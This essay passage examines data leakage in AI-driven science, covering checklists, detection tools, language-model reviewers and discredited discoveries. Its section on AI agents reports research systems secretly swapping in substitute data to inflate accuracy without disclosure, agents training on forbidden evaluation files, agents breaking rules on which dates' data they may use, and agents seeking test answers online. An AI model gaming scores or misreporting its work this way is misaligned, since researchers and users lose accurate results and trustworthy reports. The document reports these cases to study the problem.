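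They admit much of this. Nobody can check the answers without the code and data, and a confident wrong answer may reassure a reviewer who would otherwise be suspicious. They argue that an explicit false statement is at least easier to challenge than a missing one. They also expect subtle leaks to get through in a field where neither researchers nor reviewers know much about machine learning.

The *REFORMS* checklist, published in *Science Advances* in 2024, is broader than the model info sheet. Its 32 items cover eight kinds of pitfall, including leakage. That makes it more useful for judging a whole study, but it devotes less space to leakage.

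There appears to be no published evidence on how often researchers use either form or whether papers that include one contain fewer errors. DataEval's software guide adopts the eight types of leakage, but this is evidence only that the classification has spread. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research finding that checklists improved reporting in the few fields that adopted them. Better reporting might help reviewers find leaks, but it doesn't ensure that the analysis is correct.

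### Software that prevents or detects leaks

Software can automate some of the work of preventing leakage. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, a "pipeline" bundles the pre-processing with the model and refits both in every round of cross-validation. This removes a group of errors with almost no extra effort, although by Roth's measurements many of them are among the least harmful.

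Ordinary pipelines do not account for which rows belong together. Korkmaz's *bioLeak* describes a toolkit for biomedical data that aims to prevent and diagnose leakage when samples share subjects, batches or studies. The toolkit still relies on the researcher having recorded these groupings.

Other programs inspect existing code. Roth describes a 2025 tool by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković that, without running the code, identifies which operations mix training and test data. Its precision is 93%, so 93 of every 100 warnings are correct, but precision doesn't measure how many leaks the tool misses. Another 2025 tool, by Truong and colleagues, uses a language model to suggest corrections in Jupyter notebooks, where many scientists write their analyses.

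Roth wants to go further and make leaky steps impossible to write. In the proposed design, which Roth is also building into a software package, the program allows only one evaluation on each test set per session, fits all pre-processing after the split, and rejects data it has not registered. The one-evaluation limit is meant to prevent the selection errors that pipelines don't. A determined researcher could presumably start a new session and test again, so the limit prevents accidental reuse of the test set better than deliberate reuse.

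None of these programs can detect from the code that doctors prescribe antibiotics after they suspect sepsis, or that a test hospital's patients differ from the patients the claim is about. Two of the three arguments in the model info sheet depend on this kind of knowledge.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models do have some of that knowledge, and they can read a description of a study as well as its code. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether models can recognise a flawed experiment. They took experiments from 981 machine-learning papers, described each in about 1,000 words, and had a language model write a second version with one serious flaw added. The change typically affected 2% of the text. The tested models saw both versions and had to pick the sounder one. They got credit only if they chose correctly when the pair was shown in both orders,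 which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

The best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, succeeded on about 78% to 79% of the 1,858 pairs. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers on those. Counting the refusals as errors would lower its score to 73.5%. The models are probably somewhat more able than these scores suggest, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy and, judging by their human reviewers' verdicts, only about 86% of the remaining pairs contain a clear and consequential flaw.

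About 52 of the pairs (2.8%) involve leakage. Ebadian and colleagues chart the models' accuracy on these pairs but don't give the figure in the text. With so few pairs, a score near 78% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test can't show whether models are better or worse at spotting leakage than other flaws.

A reviewer normally sees one study, without a correct version beside it. When the models rated each design separately, all of them did worse. The best, Opus 5, rated the sound design higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

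The errors often came from misjudging a flaw that the model had detected. In one case, a model identified that a design leaked information about the right answers, then preferred it because the leak was "explicitly disclosed". Language models used to read model info sheets might likewise count a frank description of a mistake in the paper's favour.

Ebadian and colleagues gave two models more specific instructions on a set of difficult pairs. Both did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind. This suggests that a reviewer should ask a model about each type of leakage instead of asking whether a study is sound. But every pair contained a flaw of the kind named, so the results do not show how often a model would raise a false alarm about a clean study. The models also judged written plans, while the imputation errors in the civil war papers were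 in the code and the data.

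## Do the findings justify scepticism about AI-for-science claims?

Kapoor and Narayanan think the findings justify scepticism, and their later writing goes well beyond the 2023 article. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they blame hype for much of the problem. A researcher who expects a model to work and gets a poor score tends to assume a mistake and keep adjusting the model, even though the outcome may be hard to predict. A good score gets much less scrutiny, although a surprisingly good one is a warning sign of leakage. If the score beats all expectations, the researcher may decide that the model has found patterns no human could see.

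The inflated score then becomes the benchmark for later work. Kapoor and Narayanan report that frustrated researchers have told them privately that sound work has become impossible to publish in some areas, because models without leakage cannot match the scores of models with it. This evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism is plausible. After 2016, anyone who modelled civil war correctly and got an AUC of about 0.8 was competing with a published 0.94.

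In April 2025 they took the argument to *Nature* in a comment, *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*, which warns that AI could do science more harm than good unless researchers have clear protocols for catching errors. It also draws an analogy with early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They kept their model accurate by adding small circles to the planets' paths, but no gain in accuracy would have led them to the right theory. This worry differs from leakage because the astronomers' predictions really were good.

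Two months later Kapoor and Narayanan wrote to the offices of two US senators who were planning a programme to speed up American science. Their letter, *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), raises "the possibility that in many fields, the majority of AI-enabled research is flawed". It opposes further incentives for scientists to adopt AI. They argue that these incentives are already strong, citing a study in which researchers who adopted AI published 67% more papers and received three times as many citations. They would rather the money went to training, reproducibility studies and tools that detect errors.

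### From leaky papers to "AI-enabled research"

The letter calls the compilation of flawed papers "our systematic review", but the compilation gathered existing audits, so it cannot show what share of papers have errors.

Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that medicine dominates their list because medical researchers check each other's work more carefully. If they are right, a field's absence from the list doesn't show that its papers are sound. This is a reasonable argument for being unsure about fields nobody has audited, but it isn't evidence that most of their papers are flawed. When Destefanis and colleagues drew a random sample of papers on software defects, about a quarter had the most basic error.

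A flawed paper may have a correct result. Some leaks barely change the score, and even a severe one removes the support for a claim without making it false. Kapoor and Narayanan redid the analyses only for civil war prediction, so their list of affected papers doesn't show how many of the other claims would fail if the leakage were corrected.

The largest extrapolation is from predictive models to "AI-enabled research". The audits cover models that researchers trained to predict an outcome and then scored, but a chemist who uses a language model to search the literature makes no claim that depends on a test score. The adoption figures also combine these uses. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the study behind its graphs counts every kind of engagement with AI, including philosophical criticism of it.

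Narayanan and Kapoor have other grounds for the wider claim. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, they argue that most uses of AI in research amount to writing software, which scientists are notoriously bad at. They cite a 2016 study that found errors caused by Excel in one in five genetics papers, such as gene names turned into dates. Peer reviewers seldom look at code. These are good reasons to expect mistakes from generative AI too, but at the time they only suspected that such mistakes would be widespread.

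One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay presents itself as an answer to AI leaders who predict a century of progress in a decade, but discusses the language models of July 2025, while those leaders have very different future systems in mind. The objection is fair when applied to the forecasts. It is weaker against the argument about leakage, because a more capable model trained on a leaky table will exploit the leak at least as well as a weaker one. Several researchers have tested whether more capable systems would avoid building the leaky table in the first place.

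Neither the essays nor the letter dismisses AI altogether. "Our point isn't that AI is useless to scientists," AI Snake Oil says, and both authors use it in their own research. Their advice on incentives can be right even if most papers are sound, but only if the next grant would do more good funding checks than funding AI adoption. That may well be true, but a count of errors can't establish it, because it leaves out what researchers discovered by adopting AI.

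### Three discredited discoveries

Only some of the best-known failures in AI-driven science involve leakage, and the clearest example is a 2020 *Nature* paper by Poore and colleagues, which reported that machine learning could tell cancer types apart from traces of microbial DNA in tumours and blood. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, a 2023 reanalysis by Gihawi and colleagues, found that much of the supposedly microbial DNA was human. The processing meant to remove differences between laboratories had also given each cancer type distinctive values, even for microbes whose raw counts were almost all zero. A model could then identify the cancer type from values that the processing had created. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage well, since the link between inputs and outcome was spurious and came from pre-processing. *Nature* retracted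 Poore's paper in 2024.

The enzyme case is harder to classify. Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, describes a *Nature Communications* paper in which researchers used data on 22 million enzymes to build a model that predicts an enzyme's function from its amino-acid sequence. They used separate training, validation and test sets, then applied the model to 450 enzymes of unknown function and tested three of the predictions in the laboratory. Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist who had studied one of the 450 for over a decade, noticed that its predicted function was one she had already disproved. She then found hundreds of errors, and 135 of the "novel" results were already in UniProt, a public protein database.

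Thomas calls the 135 results "significant data leakage". That is right if those entries, or close copies of them, were in the training data and the authors counted the matches as successful predictions, because the model would have been looking up answers. If the entries were not in the training data, the model may have predicted those functions fairly, and the mistake was to call them new. Either way, an overlap in the final list does not by itself show that the score on the original test set was too high. The model also made errors of a clearly different kind, such as predicting that one *E. coli* enzyme makes a substance that *E. coli* doesn't make, and giving twelve different enzymes the same narrow function.

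Leakage had little to do with the objections to two *Nature* papers from December 2023, which claimed that AI had found more than 2.2 million new materials and that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of them. According to AI Snake Oil, critics found that most of the 41 were misidentified and the rest were already known, and judged a sample of 250 compounds from the larger set to be mostly junk. Separating training data from test data more carefully would not have fixed these problems.

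### When AI agents do the analysis

AI agents now choose the features, write the code and report the score, so they can make the same mistakes as human analysts. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build models that predict which hospital patients will die. The data included information that is not available when a patient arrives, such as length of stay, procedures and later complications. In the main experiment, each agent examined synthetic hospital records with Python, then chose a design.

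When told only to get the highest AUC, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each chose a leaking column in all ten runs. When Bao and colleagues added that the prediction had to be made at admission, neither chose one in any of ten runs, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 31%. Older models still leaked under the same instruction, GPT-4o in four of ten runs and an earlier DeepSeek model in nine. A single chat test of Claude Fable 5.1 showed no leak with or without the instruction.

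Length of stay can't be defended as a predictor, because nobody knows it until the patient has left or died. Some of the other columns can be, since the first instruction never said when the prediction would happen, and whether a feature is legitimate depends on the claim. The fault isn't unique to language models, because a simple program that adds whichever feature most improves the score picked the same columns. It kept picking them after Bao and colleagues disguised the column names.

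On real records from 430,731 admissions to one American hospital, the leaking columns raised AUC by only 0.07 but raised the area under the precision–recall curve by 0.38. The second measure reflects how many of the patients a model flags go on to die, and it is more informative when deaths are rare. A reader who saw only the AUC might not notice anything odd. Bao and colleagues ran the commercial models only on synthetic data and used simpler programs and small local models for the hospital records. Clinical experts have not yet validated the team's rules for what counts as a leak.

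Researchers have found subtler faults in systems that automate a whole study, from idea to finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that no legitimate method could be expected to score much above 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test labels.

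Neither system had, but in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of 97% or more because it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had created. Its papers did not always mention the change. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs and did not disclose it either time.

Luo and colleagues then tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. They showed each system five candidates, with the test scores reversed so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with 0% when its test score was also the worst. For Agent Laboratory the figures were 10% and 1%. Luo and colleagues call this post-hoc selection and list it separately from leakage, but Sasse and colleagues would count it as leakage. An outsider would struggle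 to detect this from the finished paper. A language model given only the paper was no better than chance at identifying leaks the researchers had planted, but with the logs and code it was right 80% of the time.

These systems ran on models that are now old, but newer ones have not done well either. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), reviewers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the review. These defects include problems other than leakage, so the figure is weak evidence of how common leakage is.

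Agents can also score higher by breaking the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, some runs trained on the labelled file meant for evaluation. They scored between 0.786 and 0.829 on a further, hidden test set, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.770. Part of the gain was real, because the forbidden file contained examples from the same year as the hidden test, but training on it removed the only check on the models that a user could see. Correct answers can hide broken rules too. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a test of agents on investment research, found that 193 of 380 audited runs with the right result had broken its rules on which dates' data an agent may use.

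Agents can also check research, on a scale no panel of reviewers could manage. Scientists working with the research system *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used separate audit agents to prevent test-set leakage and catch forbidden downloads. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to check the code and data of 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial, and this kind of check can miss leakage. Wang's civil war paper would have passed because its code reproduces the published numbers exactly.

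### Answers in the training text

Language models bring another kind of leakage, which no split of the data can remove. If a researcher tests whether a model can predict the results of published experiments, and the papers were online when the developer gathered the training text, that text may include the results. Setting some of the experiments aside as a test set doesn't help, because the training text may include their results too. Luo and colleagues consider such contamination "almost inevitable" with existing datasets, so they invented their own task. The usual remedy is to test on problems published after the model's training data end, which *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, also recommends.

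That remedy is not enough for an agent that can search the web. *Glasseek* (2026) found that the agent Agents-A1 tried to reach material about the test itself in 11.2% of its runs. Its accuracy on those runs was 91.6% without safeguards and 46.5% with them. A 45-point drop on 11.2% of runs should lower the overall score by about five points, and the score did fall from 63.4 to 58.3. The agent looked these answers up rather than remembering them. Remembered answers are harder to measure, because nobody can block a model's memory and run the same test again.

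Data leakage is a particularly direct problem for agents that build machine-learning models, because developers often test them on old public competitions whose winning solutions are online. Some developers also give their agents a library of advice drawn from competition websites. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) notes that these developers typically do not report whether the library excludes the competitions used for testing.

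Kapoor and Narayanan have written less about present-day science since they renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and turned to AI's medium-term effects. But in May 2026 they and three co-authors raised the same worry about Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916. Students write toy operating systems as coursework, and many of these systems are online. Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders could not check how much the agents had copied. The five still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

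### What a claim rests on

The right degree of scepticism depends more on the evidence behind a claim than on whether AI was involved. Any kind of leakage can affect a score measured on data that the researchers held back themselves. Such a score deserves the most suspicion when it is much higher than those in earlier work, when the dataset is small, or when the code is unavailable.

A blind contest prevents most forms of leakage. In CASP, a protein-structure competition that has run since the 1990s, organisers give out the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Entrants therefore cannot train on the answers or choose among models by test score. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won the 2020 round by a wide margin, and leakage is not a plausible explanation for that. Thomas points out that this required a public archive of protein structures,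 begun in the 1970s, and a dedicated, funded committee to run the contest. A blind test can still be unrepresentative, since CASP can include only proteins whose structures somebody has managed to determine.

Most fields have nothing like CASP, but researchers have begun to build blind tests for AI agents. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) asks agents to rank the outcomes of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. A hundred of its tasks come from recent papers, and the software stops a run if the agent finds the source. Another 16 come from unpublished laboratory work, so the answers cannot come from a search or the model's training data. A good score on these 16 would be more convincing than one on the other hundred, but the sample is small.

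Laboratory confirmation of a new prediction is also strong evidence, but only for the predictions that somebody tests. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, reports that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, though each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. The enzyme paper shows the danger of testing too few predictions, since its researchers checked only three out of 450. The AI developer Google DeepMind, in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

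The critique does not apply to computer-checked proofs, because they do not rest on a test score. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes this check is valid even if it borrows an idea from a similar problem in the training data.

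Narayanan and Kapoor do have another argument that applies to proofs, which is that mathematicians want understanding and not just a list of true statements. They recall that William Thurston proved the main theorems in one area of geometry so quickly, and wrote them up so tersely, that other mathematicians left the field while many good questions were still open. AI could have the same effect on a larger scale. They allow that pure mathematics is an extreme case, and that people may care mostly about the result when forecasting weather or making new materials.
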